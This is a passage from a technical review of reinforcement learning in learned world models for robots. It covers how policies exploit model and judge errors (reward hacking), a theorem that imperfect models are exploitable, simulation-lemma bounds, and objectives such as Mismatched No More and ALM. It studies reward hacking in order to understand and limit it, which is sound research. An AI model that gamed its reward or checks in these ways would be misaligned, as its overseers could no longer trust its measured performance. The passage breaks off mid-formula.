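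The choice of transition model can greatly affect what a policy learns. *Reinforcing VLAs in Task-Agnostic World Models* (2026) reports training a policy in three video models of increasing accuracy, using a vision-language model (a network that answers questions about images) to judge success. On a suite of tasks with different objects, training raised the policy's success rate by 0.8 percentage points in the least accurate model, 13.8 in the next and 33.4 in the most accurate. Training in the least accurate model had little benefit, but it did not make the policy worse.

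Jiang and colleagues compared two judges, a small classifier that reports only success or failure and a much larger vision-language model that rates progress from 0 to 10. In their set-up, policies learned faster early on with the larger judge, but reached a similar level in the end with either one.

Even when a world model generates accurate video, errors in judging that video can make training useless. In *From Demonstrations to Rewards* (2026), a vision-language model with a generic prompt judged a robot that was learning to assemble a nut. The predicted reward rose during training, but the robot never completed the task. Comparing the predicted reward with the true reward showed that the vision-language model often reported success too early.

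Zhu and colleagues report that their classifier reached an F1 score above 0.95 on every task, and they conclude that it effectively mitigates reward hacking. (F1 combines the share of reported successes that are real with the share of real successes that the classifier finds, and 1 is perfect.) But the classifier may be less accurate on the videos that an optimised policy produces than on the videos used to test it. It also examines overlapping clips of eight frames and reports success if any one of them passes its threshold, so a single misleading clip can make a failed attempt count as a success, however long the video is.

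*Dream to Remember* (2026) describes a reward that depends on the latent state of a frozen world model. A small classifier uses this state to predict whether the task is complete. Its training examples come only from demonstrations, with states after completion as positives and a sample of the other states as negatives. The examples therefore include unfinished work, but not the failures that a new policy might produce.

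In that system, each imagined step earns a reward if the classifier predicts that the task is complete, and the rollout ends once the classifier's confidence exceeds 0.90. This keeps the policy from collecting more reward after it has finished, but in principle it also gives the policy an incentive to stay just below the limit. If the classifier counts anything above 0.5 as complete, a policy that holds the classifier's confidence at 0.8 for ten steps collects ten rewards, while one that goes straight to 0.95 collects one. If accurate latent states would not have produced the same series of values, this would be manipulation of the latent state, even with the model and classifier frozen.

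### Why many policies still work on real robots

Some world models predict the performance of existing policies well. *PlayWorld* (2026) tests each of a range of policies in 20 real attempts and 50 attempts in the model, and finds a correlation of 0.88 between real and predicted success rates. A model can have a high correlation and still have a constant bias, since one that added 20 points to every policy's success rate would have a correlation of 1.

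*DreamTrue* (2026) measures bias in predicted success rates, using 240 action sequences from four policies. The line fitted to the comparison models' predictions is y = 0.919x + 0.087, where x is the true success rate and y the predicted one. A policy that succeeds 10 per cent of the time is therefore predicted to succeed about 18 per cent of the time, and one that succeeds 90 per cent of the time about 91 per cent. The overestimate is largest for weak policies because the comparison models showed failed grasps as completed. DreamTrue's own training reduced the average error from 12.9 to 7.1 points and removed almost all of the bias.

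None of these policies were trained inside the model used to evaluate them. *How Should World Models Be Evaluated for Embodied Decision-Making?* (2026) argues that tests with fixed policies cannot detect failures that optimisation causes. It recommends measuring the gap between predicted and real results for policies optimised against the model, a practice it describes as not yet standard.

An example shows why the two kinds of test can disagree. Suppose that 1,000 policies all succeed half the time, and that the model's estimates of their success rates contain random errors with a standard deviation of 5 points. The average estimate is correct, but the highest will typically be around 66 per cent. Training selects for high estimates, so it tends to find policies whose performance the model overestimates.

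Stronger counter-evidence comes from policies that researchers trained in a model and then ran on a physical robot. The table gives the number of successes before and after this training, calculated from published success rates where necessary.

| Experiment | Robot | Attempts per policy | Successes before | Successes after |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Zhu and colleagues | Mobile ALOHA | 30 | 16 | 21 |
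| Jiang and colleagues | Franka Panda | 90 | 46 | 72 |
| Jiang and colleagues | AgileX Piper | 90 | 14 | 26 |
| Chen and colleagues | Unitree G1 | 40 | 27 | 32 |

All four results are improvements, although two of them rest on only five additional successes. The largest gain is clear evidence that training in an imperfect model can improve real performance. These numbers don't measure how much of the imagined success was false. If a policy's success rate rises from 51 to 80 per cent on the robot but reaches 95 per cent in the model, the policy has both learned the task and exploited the model's errors.

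Li, Krause and Hutter (2025), in *Robotic World Model*, trained policies for walking robots in a network that predicts the robot's sensor readings and its contacts with the ground. They calculate the reward from these predictions instead of using a learned reward model, so prediction errors are the only model errors left to exploit. They warn that policies can exploit them and that long rollouts make the problem worse. Even so, they trained over rollouts of 100 steps and report that the policies worked on a four-legged robot and a humanoid with minimal loss of performance. For the four-legged robot, 100 steps correspond to two seconds of movement, according to *Auditing a Learned Simulator for Legged Robots* (2026).

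The set-ups that transferred well had several features that the Doom experiment lacked. In the three arm and humanoid studies in the table, the policy had first learned to imitate demonstrations and could already complete the tasks some of the time. Training could therefore improve behaviour that worked, and real successes competed with false ones in each group of attempts. Dreamer 4's Minecraft policy also started from recorded human play. In the Doom experiment, C had to learn to dodge from scratch inside the model.

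The training data also matched the policy more closely. Zhu and colleagues first trained their video model on a large collection of robot recordings, most of which show successes. They found that this left the model unable to simulate failures faithfully, so they added recordings of the policy's own attempts. Jiang and colleagues also began with the policy's own attempts, and Li and colleagues collected new data in every training cycle. Jiang and colleagues found that adding data from the improved policy helped more than adding the same amount from the initial policy. Adding 1,000 attempts by the initial policy to their first 1,500 raised average success by 1.7 points. The full method, which added 1,000 attempts by the improved policy instead, scored 5.0 points higher than that.

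In all of these experiments, updating the policy did not directly change the transition model or the reward calculation. The researchers also tested the finished policies outside the model, the measure that *From Generation to Simulation* (2026) recommends in place of video quality. *World Models for Embodied Intelligence* (2026), a review, identifies model exploitation as the characteristic failure of this kind of training. It warns that even if a model's data cover a policy's actions, this does not establish that the policy has improved in reality.

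The published successes may give too favourable a picture, because researchers can avoid models they know to be unreliable. For example, the system in *Dream to Remember* also worked with a second world model, but the researchers trained no reward model in that model's latent space because they judged its predictions too inaccurate for optimising a policy inside it.

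## When an imperfect model must rank policies wrongly

The robot studies limited exploitation by training their video models on better data. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* asks whether a model can become accurate enough that no policy can exploit it. It shows that if the set of available policies is large enough, a useful model is safe only if its ranking of them matches the real one exactly, including ties. If the model gets even one tie wrong, it also reverses the real order of some pair of policies.

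### A definition based on order

Let J(π) be the return of a policy π in the real environment and Ĵ(π) its return in the learned model, with the same reward function in both. The real and learned transition models are exploitable, relative to a set of policies, if the set contains two policies π and π′ such that

J(π) > J(π′) and Ĵ(π′) > Ĵ(π).

In the wine stain example, scrubbing actually earns 8 and vacuuming earns 0, but the model assigns them 8 and 10, so the pair meets the definition.

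Whether a model is exploitable depends only on the order of the returns it predicts, not their size. A model that halves every policy's return is wrong about all of them, but it isn't exploitable because it keeps them in the right order. If the brush removes a stain 70 per cent of the time and the vacuum 69 per cent, a model that puts the vacuum at 71 per cent is exploitable, even though its only error is 2 percentage points.

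By definition, two kinds of model never rank a worse policy above a better one. A trivial model gives every policy in the set the same return. The low-temperature Doom model was close to trivial, since nearly every policy survived to the time limit in it. An equivalent model ranks the policies in the order of their real returns.

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* had already defined hackable reward functions in the same way, by comparing two reward functions in one environment. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* (2025) calls this definition canonical but "particularly strict", because a single reversed pair of policies meets it.

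### Why large policy sets contain a reversed pair

The main theorem covers any policy set that contains an open subset, meaning that the set includes some policy and every other policy with close enough action probabilities. On such a set, two transition models are exploitable unless one is trivial or the two are equivalent.

Suppose a robot can toss a weighted coin before it starts to decide which policy to follow. The best policy earns 10 and the worst earns 0, both in the model and in reality, while scrubbing earns 8 in reality but 6 in the model. If the robot follows the best policy with probability 0.7 and the worst otherwise, it earns 7 on average in both. Scrubbing is therefore better than the coin toss in reality but worse in the model. The model ranks these two options wrongly even though its only error is to underrate scrubbing.

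Many learned policies are stationary, meaning they use the same action probabilities whenever the state is the same, so they cannot remember the result of a coin toss. In a hallway, a robot that tosses once between "always go left" and "always go right" reaches one end, while a robot that tosses at every step drifts back and forth. The proof for stationary policies therefore uses gradients.

The gradient of the return gives the direction in which small changes to the action probabilities raise the return fastest. Suppose p is the probability that the robot looks under the table and q is the probability that it picks the brush. Near the current policy, the real return rises by 2 per unit of p and 1 per unit of q, while the model's return rises by 2 and 1.2. Lowering p by 0.055 and raising q by 0.1 changes the real return by −0.11 + 0.10 = −0.01 and the model's return by −0.11 + 0.12 = +0.01.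 Because the two returns change in opposite directions, the policies before and after this step form a reversed pair. Such a step exists wherever the two gradients point in different directions.

The remaining case is that the gradients point the same way throughout the open subset. For a finite number of states and actions, the return is a ratio of two polynomials in the action probabilities, so if the gradients align throughout a small region, they align everywhere. Any two policies with the same real return can then be joined by a path along which the real return stays constant, and because the gradients align, the model's return stays constant along it too. Two policies with the same real return therefore have the same return in the model, and a policy with a higher real return always has a higher return in the model. This makes the two models equivalent, which the theorem rules out by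 assumption.

The theorem still applies if unrealistic policies are excluded. It holds for the set of policies whose return is within any fixed distance of the best, however small, and for the set of policies that, in each state, choose one action at least 99 per cent of the time, though that action may differ between states.

### How exploitation relates to reward hacking

*Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* had proved the same theorem for pairs of reward functions, but its method does not extend to changes in the transition model. A policy's return is the sum, over all states and actions, of the expected number of visits (with later visits discounted) times the reward. The return is linear in the reward because changing the reward function does not change the visits. A change to the transition model does change them, and a change at one step affects all later steps. The gradient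 argument works for both kinds of change, and the older theorem follows as a special case.

Every case of exploitation can be turned into a case of hacking. Suppose that in reality policy A scrubs three times and vacuums once, policy B scrubs once and vacuums three times, and A has the higher real return. We can define a new reward for each action as B's visits minus A's, which gives −2 for scrubbing and +2 for vacuuming. A then scores −4 and B scores +4, so the new reward reverses the original ranking. This works for any two policies with different real returns. The result is weak because the learned model is used only to choose the two policies, and the new reward may be one that nobody ever considered using.

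The reverse does not hold. Suppose one reward function gives a reward of 1 for every step of scrubbing, and another gives 1 for every step of vacuuming. Always scrubbing is better than always vacuuming under the first function and worse under the second. No error in the transition model could reverse either ranking, because each reward depends only on the robot's action.

### Finite sets of policies

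A developer who chooses among twenty trained policies has a finite set, which contains no open subset. For reward functions, finite sets bring some relief. *Defining and Characterizing Reward Hacking* proves that every reward function then has an unhackable partner that is neither trivial nor equivalent to it, for example one that turns a strict preference into a tie. (*Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* adds a minor condition that the original proof relies on but the theorem does not state: the policies' visit counts must not all lie on one line.)

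Transition models have no such guarantee. Suppose a robot starts in the kitchen or the hall with equal probability and earns 1 for each step it mops in the kitchen or vacuums in the hall. However it moves between the rooms, a policy that always uses the right tool earns 1 at every step, one that always uses the wrong tool earns nothing, and one that always mops earns an amount in between. The ranking of these three policies is the same under every transition model, so no pair of models can be both unexploitable and non-equivalent.

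The guarantee fails here because all models rank these policies correctly, which is harmless. Some other finite sets are unsafe. For example, the wine stain model is exploitable even when the set contains only scrubbing and vacuuming. The paper leaves open whether any general condition separates safe finite sets from unsafe ones. A developer can check a small set directly by testing its policies outside the model. *Repairing Reward Functions with Feedback to Mitigate Reward Hacking* uses only two policies, the one that is optimal for the learned reward and a reference policy, so only one comparison matters.

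### The safe horizon

Many reversed pairs are too close to matter, like the difference of 0.01 above. The relaxed definition therefore counts a pair only if both gaps exceed a tolerance ε:

J(π) − J(π′) > ε and Ĵ(π′) − Ĵ(π) > ε.

In the wine stain example, the real gap is 8 and the gap in the model is 2. The smaller gap sets the limit on ε, so the models are ε-exploitable for any ε below 2. The harm can exceed this limit, since a robot that follows this model loses 8.

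Two numbers determine how large a reversal can be. The model error δ is the largest amount by which the model misjudges the probability of any event at the next step, for the worst choice of state and action. If the vacuum cleans a dirty room 70 per cent of the time and the model has 95 per cent, δ is at least 0.25. The effective horizon H = 1/(1 − γ) is roughly the number of future steps that count. With rewards between 0 and 1, it is also the highest possible return. No pair of policies can be ε-exploitable as long as

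H ≤ [1 + ε + √((1 − ε)² + 4ε/δ)] / 2.

For ε = 1 and δ = 0.001, the safe horizon is 32.6 steps, which corresponds to γ ≈ 0.969. A simpler and slightly stricter rule, H < √(ε/δ), gives 31.6. Setting the two sides of the exact formula equal and solving for ε gives the smallest tolerance that the theorem guarantees:

ε = δH(H − 1) / (1 + δ(H − 1)).

This expression comes from the simulation lemma, a standard result introduced by Kearns and Singh in 2002. The lemma limits how far a policy's return in a model can be from its return in reality. When the model's rewards are correct, the classical limit is δH(H − 1). *An Optimal Tightness Bound for the Simulation Lemma* (Lobel and Parr, 2024) showed that this overcounts the error. The classical proof adds a new error of δ at every step, so with δ = 0.01 it has counted all of the probability as misplaced after 100 steps, and it keeps adding more.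 Lobel and Parr instead tracked how much probability the model and reality still share, which is at least (1 − δ)ᵗ after t steps, or about 37 per cent in this example. Their version supplies the denominator in the formula for ε.

If the lemma limits the error in every policy's return to ε, no ε-exploitable pair exists. The two gaps in such a pair add up to more than 2ε, and their sum cannot exceed the sum of the errors in the two policies' returns, so at least one return must be wrong by more than ε.

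| Model error δ | Discount γ | Horizon H (highest possible return) | Classical limit | Guaranteed tolerance ε |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.001 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.09 | 0.09 |
| 0.001 | 0.99 | 100 | 9.9 | 9.0 |
| 0.001 | 0.997 | 333 | 111 | 83 |
| 0.01 | 0.9 | 10 | 0.9 | 0.83 |
| 0.01 | 0.99 | 100 | 99 | 50 |
| 0.01 | 0.997 | 333 | 1,108 | 256 |

At DreamerV3's discount of 0.997, a model whose error δ never exceeds a tenth of a percentage point could still rank two policies in the wrong order when their returns differ by a quarter of the maximum. To reduce that gap to 1 per cent of the maximum, δ would have to be about 0.00003. DreamerV3's short rollouts of 16 steps don't shorten the horizon H, because the critic estimates the rewards after those steps and learns mostly from the same model.

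No better general guarantee is possible. Suppose a robot has two charging docks in a clean room. The left dock is safe, but each step in the right dock carries a 0.001 probability of a leak that permanently ruins the floor. The learned model swaps the two docks. At H = 100, always using the left dock earns 100 in reality and always using the right dock earns 91, while the model predicts the reverse. Both gaps equal the 9.0 in the table.

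Most models do not reach this worst case. *Imperfect World Models are Exploitable* compares the formula with actual reversals in small three-state examples at H = 10, where a single number sets the policy. One model with error δ = 0.64 had a largest reversal of 4.35, against a limit of 8.52, while another with a larger error of 0.81 had a largest reversal of only 0.66. The size of the error is therefore a poor guide to how exploitable a particular model is.

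The formula also understates how much return a developer can lose. Lobel and Parr note that the best policy in the model can fall short of the best real policy by up to twice the limit on the error in returns. At H = 100 and δ = 0.001, the loss can be as high as 18.

### Whether training finds the reversed pairs

The theorem proves that a reversed pair exists, but it doesn't prove that training will move from the better policy to the worse one. In the example with p and q, the gradients of the real and imagined returns differ by only about 4 degrees, so a small step along the model's gradient also raises the real return. Only about 2 per cent of directions raise one return while lowering the other. Training does harm once it reaches policies where the gradients differ by more than a right angle, because a small step along the model's gradient then lowers the real return. *Defining and Characterizing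 Reward Hacking* describes experiments that fit this pattern, in which the true reward rose with the proxy at first and then suddenly collapsed.

That paper also warns that hackability is "far from a guarantee of hacking". Some reversed pairs matter little because the policy that is better in reality scores badly on the proxy, so training is unlikely to find it. For example, an agent learning to wash dishes will not stumble on a solution to climate change. The paper suggests weighting reversed pairs by the chance that training encounters them, but leaves this to future work.

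This limit weakens the result for latent models as much as for other models. It helps explain why policies trained in flawed video models still improved on real robots. But as the example of the 1,000 policies showed, training favours policies that the model overrates.

### From finite worlds to latent states

The theorem also assumes a finite number of states, all of which the agent can observe. A neural network that acts on images or latent states has far fewer weights than possible inputs, so it cannot set its action probabilities separately for each input. The policies it can represent therefore contain no open subset of the set of all policies, and the theorem does not strictly apply. The local argument still applies, because if the gradients of the real and imagined returns with respect to the network's weights point in different directions, a small change to the weights gives a reversed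 pair. The theorem no longer guarantees that these directions differ somewhere, but with millions of weights, perfect agreement would be a remarkable coincidence.

The safe horizon shrinks more. Suppose a model always predicts a cup one pixel away from where it lands. It gives the real image no probability, so δ = 1, although the error may be harmless. The guaranteed tolerance is then H − 1, nearly the whole return. Because δ is a maximum, one badly modelled corner of the room has the same effect. *Hallucination in World Models is Predictable and Preventable* (Hansen and Wang, 2026) proposes that such errors concentrate in situations that the training data rarely cover.

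Other versions of the simulation lemma use an average error instead. *Reward-Free Curricula for Training Robust World Models* (2023) averages the error over the states and actions that a policy visits in the model, then multiplies it by 2γ/(1 − γ)². If the model is completely wrong at one step in 10,000 and otherwise perfect, then at γ = 0.99 the policy's return is off by at most 2 out of a possible 100, compared with 99 under the worst-case formula. But the average depends on the policy. If training steers the policy into the faulty situation at one step in 100, the limit rises to 198, which guarantees nothing because no policy can earn more than 100.

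Hidden states add more sources of error. *The Wasserstein Believer* (Avalos, Delgrange and colleagues, 2023) proves a limit of this kind for an agent that learns both a latent model and a rule for updating its beliefs. The limit includes the transition error and errors in predicted observations, in the belief update, and in the transitions expected from the belief. If each of these four errors averages 0.001 at γ = 0.99, with a maximum reward of 1 and no other errors, the limit is about 40 out of a possible 100. The transition error alone would give 9.9.

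The guarantee depends on conditions that many latent models do not meet. The agent must be able to see the true state of the environment during training, for example through a simulator's memory or extra sensors in a laboratory, and the policy's updates must not change the network that computes the agent's beliefs. The limit is also an average over the histories that the current policy produces, so it does not cover a new policy that behaves differently.

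*Approximate Model-Based Shielding for Safe Reinforcement Learning* (2023) shows that if the latent state retains everything that past observations and actions reveal about the true state, reducing the error in predicted latent states also lowers an upper bound on the error in predicted true states. DreamerV3's world model is trained to reduce the latent error. But an encoder that gives clean and dirty floors the same vector violates the condition, however predictable that vector is. Partial observability therefore makes the problem worse for latent models, because a small error in predicted latent states no longer implies an accurate model.

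The theorem also treats the learned model as fixed. In joint training, it applies to each version of the model, so retraining removes some reversed pairs but leaves others unless a version ranks every policy correctly. Retraining can still make exploitation less harmful. *A Survey on Model-based Reinforcement Learning* (2022) gives a bound with one term for the model's error on the recorded data and another for the difference between the current policy and the one that collected the data. Collecting new data with the current policy reduces the second term, which fits the larger gains Jiang and colleagues saw with data from the improved policy.

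The theory takes δ as given and describes which policies could exploit it. Joint training makes the problem worse if reward-seeking updates can also change the model, because training can then create reversed pairs as well as find them. *Theoretical Foundations and Effective Algorithms for Policy-Aware Simulator Learning* (2026) argues that, because Lobel and Parr's analysis shows that the bound is tight, any improvement has to come from the objective used to train the model.

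## Training the model and the policy on one objective

Making a world model more accurate does not always make it more useful. Suppose one model of the cleaning robot's room gets every shadow wrong but predicts which tool removes which stain, while another gets the shadows right but the tools wrong. Shadows fill more of the image than stains, so the second model may have the lower prediction error, but the first leads to a better policy. Researchers call this problem objective mismatch because they train the model for accuracy but use it to find policies with high returns.

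One remedy is to train the model, as well as the policy, for high returns, but this can make good outcomes more likely in the model than they are in reality. *Mismatched No More* (Eysenbach, Khazatsky and colleagues, 2021) proposes a single objective for both that corrects for such unrealistic predictions.

### A lower bound on the real return

The derivation treats a trajectory τ, the whole sequence of states and actions in an episode, as an unobserved variable. It treats the trajectory's return R(τ), which must be positive, as the probability that the trajectory solves the task, up to a constant factor. Let p(τ) be the probability of the trajectory when the policy acts in the real environment, and q(τ) its probability when the same policy acts in the learned model. Then

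log E_p[R] = log Σ q(τ) · p(τ)R(τ)/q(τ) ≥ Σ q(τ) [log R(τ) + log(p(τ)/q(τ))].

The first step multiplies and divides by q(τ), which turns an average over real trajectories into an average over imagined ones. The second step uses Jensen's inequality, by which the logarithm of an average is at least as large as the average of the logarithms. The policy's action probabilities appear in both p and q, so they cancel in log(p/q), which compares only the transitions.

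A return is a sum of rewards at many steps, so Eysenbach and colleagues apply Jensen's inequality a second time, over the steps. The result is a new reward for each step, where s′ is the next state:

r̃ = (1 − γ) log r(s, a) + log[p(s′ | s, a) / q(s′ | s, a)] − (1 − γ) log(1 − γ)

The last term is a constant. The middle term is the correction, which is negative whenever the model gives a transition a higher probability than it really has. The model and the policy both maximise the expected discounted sum of r̃, which cannot exceed the logarithm of the real expected return for any model and policy.

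### A vacuum pass with two outcomes

Suppose one pass of the vacuum gives a return of 1 or 3, each with a true probability of 1/2, so the true average is 2. The table compares the plain imagined return with the corrected objective as the model becomes more optimistic. The last column converts the objective from a logarithm back into a return.

| Model's probability of a return of 3 | Plain imagined return | Corrected objective |
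|---|---|---|
| 0.50 (accurate) | 2.0 | 1.73 |
| 0.75 | 2.5 | 2.00 |
| 0.90 | 2.8 | 1.86 |
| 1.00 | 3.0 | 1.50 |

The plain imagined return rises until the model predicts the better outcome every time. The corrected objective is highest when the model gives the poor outcome a probability of 1/4 and the good one 3/4. The term for the poor outcome is then log 1 + log(0.5/0.25) = log 2, and the term for the good one is log 3 + log(0.5/0.75) = log 2, so the objective equals the logarithm of the true average, which is higher than the accurate model's score.

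In general, the best model for this objective multiplies each trajectory's true probability by its return:

q*(τ) = p(τ)R(τ) / Σ p(τ′)R(τ′)

If returns of 3 and 1 are equally likely, and a return of 3 means certain success while a return of 1 means success one time in three, then a pass succeeds with probability 2/3. By Bayes' rule, the share of successful passes with a return of 3 is (1/2)/(2/3) = 3/4. The best model therefore describes only the cases in which the task succeeded. A transition model has optimistic dynamics if it makes high-reward outcomes more likely than they are.

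(Eysenbach and colleagues prove the formula for a more complex version of the bound, which also learns how much weight to give each step. The best model in that version may need to remember earlier states, and they have no algorithm for training it. The simpler version is generally not exact, but it too favours outcomes with high returns.)

The correction matters most when the agent has to choose. Suppose scrubbing always earns 2.2, while vacuuming averages 2 but the optimistic model predicts 2.5. Vacuuming then ranks above scrubbing by plain imagined return. Under the corrected objective, vacuuming scores log 2 and scrubbing scores log 2.2, so scrubbing correctly ranks higher. Without the correction, training has raised vacuuming's score by changing the model, and the score would fall back to 2 if the predictions were accurate. If the higher score leads the robot to vacuum, the result is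 manipulation of the latent state.

The formula limits what an optimistic model can predict. It assigns zero probability to any outcome whose true probability is zero, and in a world without chance the best model is the true one. But facts the agent cannot observe have the same effect as chance. For example, a room might be equally likely to be clean or dirty, with a return of 3 if it is clean and 1 if it is dirty. The formula then raises the robot's belief that the room is clean from 0.5 to 0.75, even though the robot has not observed the floor.

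### Leaving out the logarithm

An earlier method, VMBPO (variational model-based policy optimization, 2020), also trains model and policy on one objective and also includes the correction log(p/q). The difference is that it uses the reward itself where Eysenbach and colleagues use its logarithm. They show that VMBPO therefore maximises the average of an exponential of the return, e^(ηR), where η is a positive constant. For small η,

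(1/η) log E[e^(ηR)] ≈ E[R] + (η/2) Var[R].

The variance term rewards risk. With η = 1, vacuuming scores 2.43 and scrubbing 2.2, so the robot vacuums and loses 0.2 per pass on average. The correction makes the objective match the exponential average exactly here, as intended, but the designer does not want to maximise that average.

Eysenbach and colleagues confirmed this in a three-state world. The state on the right gave slightly more reward than the one on the left, but wind blew the agent out of it half the time. Their method learned to go left, which yields more reward on average, while VMBPO went right. In a separate grid world, their objective stayed below the logarithm of the true return, as the theorem requires, while VMBPO's objective overestimated the return.

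VMBPO's optimism is typical of control as inference, a family of methods that assume the task has succeeded and calculate which actions probably led to the success. In a common version, the probability of success is proportional to e^R, so each trajectory gets a weight of p(τ)e^(R(τ)). If the transition probabilities can change along with the actions, they become optimistic, because good luck is also a likely explanation of success. In the vacuum example, the probability of a return of 3 rises from 0.5 to 0.88. The usual remedy is to hold the transition probabilities fixed and change only the policy.

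The same mistake can occur without a world model. A return-conditioned policy learns from recordings to predict which action an agent took, given the situation and the return that followed. A developer then enters a high return, and the policy chooses the action. Suppose the recordings contain equal numbers of vacuum passes and scrubs. Every recording with a return of 3 shows the vacuum, so a robot asked for a return of 3 always vacuums and earns 2 on average. If asked for 2.2, it would scrub and do better. The policy's predictions about the recordings are correct, but it treats the choice of the vacuum as evidence of good luck. This problem would not arise if actions fully determined returns.

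### When the correction fails

An agent cannot calculate log(p/q) because the real transition probabilities p are unknown. Eysenbach and colleagues estimate the term with a classifier, a network trained to distinguish recorded transitions from those generated by the model. A perfect classifier assigns a transition the probability C = p/(p + q) of being real, so log(C/(1 − C)) equals log(p/q).

In the vacuum example, a perfect classifier gives the optimistic model's good outcome a C of 0.4 and its poor outcome a C of 0.67. If a weaker classifier cannot distinguish real passes from generated ones and outputs 0.5 for both, the correction is zero. The objective becomes 0.75 × log 3, which corresponds to a return of 2.28. Because this exceeds the true average of 2, the objective is no longer a lower bound, and the model can increase it further by predicting a return of 3 every time. Eysenbach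 and colleagues call this dependence on the classifier the main limitation of their method.

The classifier is likely to be weakest on actions the robot has never tried in a given situation. It is trained by comparing real transitions with generated ones that start from the same recorded state and action. For an untried action, there is no recorded result to compare with the model's prediction. A new policy may choose such actions.

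The correction also checks only transitions. In the robot experiments of *Mismatched No More*, another network predicts the reward. If that network gives a high reward to a dirty floor, the correction does not penalize a model that accurately predicts the dirty floor.

In one test, Eysenbach and colleagues deliberately gave the agent a poor model that made the same predictions for every state in a 3 × 3 block of a grid, so it could not represent walls properly. The agent tried to walk through a wall without the correction, but with it avoided the places where the model was wrong and reached its goal. The researchers calculated the classifier from the true and learned transition probabilities, so the test shows the value of a nearly ideal correction rather than one learned from data.

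On simulated robots, the learned correction made performance worse. It lowers the reward wherever the model is inaccurate, and those are often the places an agent has to explore to learn. Eysenbach and colleagues therefore removed it from the policy's reward and called the result MnM-approx. They still trained the model on the estimated value of the next state combined with the classifier term. The policy thus maximised the uncorrected reward in a model trained to favour valuable states, the same combination that gave the vacuum a value of 2.5.

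The predictions did become optimistic. In a task where a robot arm has to push a puck, the model predicted that the puck would slide towards the arm before the arm had touched it. In a running task, it overestimated how likely the simulated robot was to stay upright after tripping. Both tasks are deterministic, so an ideal model would have predicted them accurately. But a network of limited size cannot represent the dynamics exactly, and its predictions can be optimistic where it is uncertain.

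Even so, the policies did well in the real tasks. MnM-approx matched MBPO, a standard method that trains its model only for accuracy, on three locomotion tasks and outperformed it on all four tasks with a robotic hand. In a drawer-opening task, MBPO's estimates of future return became very large, while those of MnM-approx were more stable and closer to the truth. One likely reason is that each imagined rollout began from a recorded state and lasted a single step, so optimistic errors could not build up. Longer rollouts lowered performance. The classifier also still restrained the model, though no longer the policy.

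### Adding the encoder to the shared objective

Aligned Latent Models (ALM), the method that Ghugare and colleagues derived from their own lower bound, extends the shared objective to the encoder. The correction for each step becomes

log e(z′ | s′) − log m(z′ | z, a),

where e is the encoder, m the latent model, z the current latent state and z′ the next one. It compares the predicted latent state with the one that the encoder produces from the next observation s′. No part of the objective requires the agent to reconstruct the observation.

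The correction in *Mismatched No More* compares the model with the real environment, which training cannot alter, but the correction in ALM compares it with the output of the encoder, which training does alter. ALM's correction can therefore miss differences that the encoder discards. If the encoder gives clean and dirty floors the same vector, the latent model can predict that vector perfectly, and the correction is zero.

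Ghugare and colleagues also train the encoder and latent model on recorded sequences to maximise the predicted rewards, plus the estimated value at the end, minus the distance between predicted and encoded latent states. If increasing one entry of the latent state z raises the predicted reward, the update pushes the encoder to increase that entry, so the encoder can learn to map an image of a dirty floor to the latent state for a clean one.

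ALM limits the effect in two ways. First, the distance term compares predictions with the output of a slowly changing copy of the encoder, so it penalizes quick drift in the latent states. Second, the reward predictor and the value estimate learn only from real rewards. Suppose half of all floors are dirty, and the encoder starts giving dirty floors the vector for clean floors. That vector now brings a reward of 1 only half the time, so training lowers the predicted reward to 0.5. This removes the score gained by relabelling, but the policy still cannot distinguish dirty floors from clean ones.

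Ghugare and colleagues tested what each part of the encoder's objective contributes. Without the distance term, performance fell sharply, and the encoder gave the same output for different states. The latent model's predictions went wrong after two steps, compared with about twenty for the full method. This is what one would expect from an encoder that outputs "clean" for every image, since only reward and value terms remained in its objective. But the experiment does not show that the shared output had a high predicted reward, and an encoder with no incentive to keep states apart might also collapse for other reasons.

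The value term makes the latent states optimistic, but removing it had little effect. Ghugare and colleagues suggest that value estimates in reinforcement learning are usually too high anyway, which may already encourage the same exploration. ALM's good results are therefore weak evidence that optimism helps. After 200,000 steps of training, ALM had the highest return on four of five simulated locomotion tasks. On a simplified humanoid it reached 5,306, while the best of the other methods reached 1,470. The agents received measurements such as joint positions, not images.

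The version that produced these results lacks the theoretical guarantee. Ghugare and colleagues gave the correction in the policy's reward a tenth of the weight that the theory prescribes and left out the logarithm of the reward, and they state that the resulting objective may not be a lower bound. When they restored the logarithm, after adding a large constant to every reward, performance stayed about the same. But with a constant that large, the logarithm is nearly linear over the range of the rewards, so the two versions differ little.

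### Why optimism can help an agent explore

Researchers also make models optimistic on purpose. *Optimistic World Models* (Mete, Sheikh and colleagues, 2026) starts from a weakness of accurate models that control theorists have known about since the 1970s. An agent that fits its model to the data and then follows the best policy for that model can settle on a poor policy that its data never contradict.

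Suppose the robot has removed stains in 60 of 100 attempts with the brush and 1 of 2 with the vacuum, and the vacuum's true success rate is 70 per cent. The best-fitting model predicts a success rate of 60 per cent for the brush and 50 per cent for the vacuum, so the robot always uses the brush. Its new data match the prediction for the brush, and it never discovers that the vacuum is better. If the model had predicted 90 per cent for the vacuum, the robot would have used it and corrected the estimate. An agent's own data therefore tend to correct predictions that are too high, but may not correct those that are too low.

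Reward-biased maximum likelihood estimation, a method from 1982, counteracts this by choosing the model that maximises

α(t) × (best return in the model) + (average log-probability of the recorded transitions),

where t is the number of steps recorded so far. The first term favours optimistic models, and the second penalises them for fitting the data less well. Raising the brush's estimated success rate to 70 per cent lowers the total log-probability of the data by 2.26, because a hundred attempts speak against it. Raising the vacuum's estimate to 70 per cent lowers it by only 0.17. The method therefore tends to be optimistic about the tool with less data, and the robot tries it.

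In problems with a finite number of states, this method finds an optimal policy in the long run if α(t) shrinks to zero but more slowly than 1/t. The optimism then lasts long enough to make the agent explore, and disappears as data accumulate.

Another approach sets a hard limit on optimism by having the agent consider only models that are statistically compatible with its data and plan with the most favourable one. Mete and colleagues mention H-UCRL (Curi and colleagues, 2020) as one way to do this with neural networks and other learned models. The "H" stands for "hallucinated", because during planning the agent has extra, imaginary controls that select the next state from the model's plausible range. If the model predicts that a pass will leave between 20 and 40 grams of dirt, the imaginary control can select 20. The robot has no such control when it cleans the real floor, and observing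 how much dirt is left there narrows the range. The model itself is still trained for accuracy, so only the plan is optimistic.

### A dynamics loss in the form of an actor loss

Mete and colleagues put the optimism into the model's parameters. They leave DreamerV3 otherwise unchanged and add this loss for the dynamics predictor:

L = −α Σ A log p(z | h) − η Σ H

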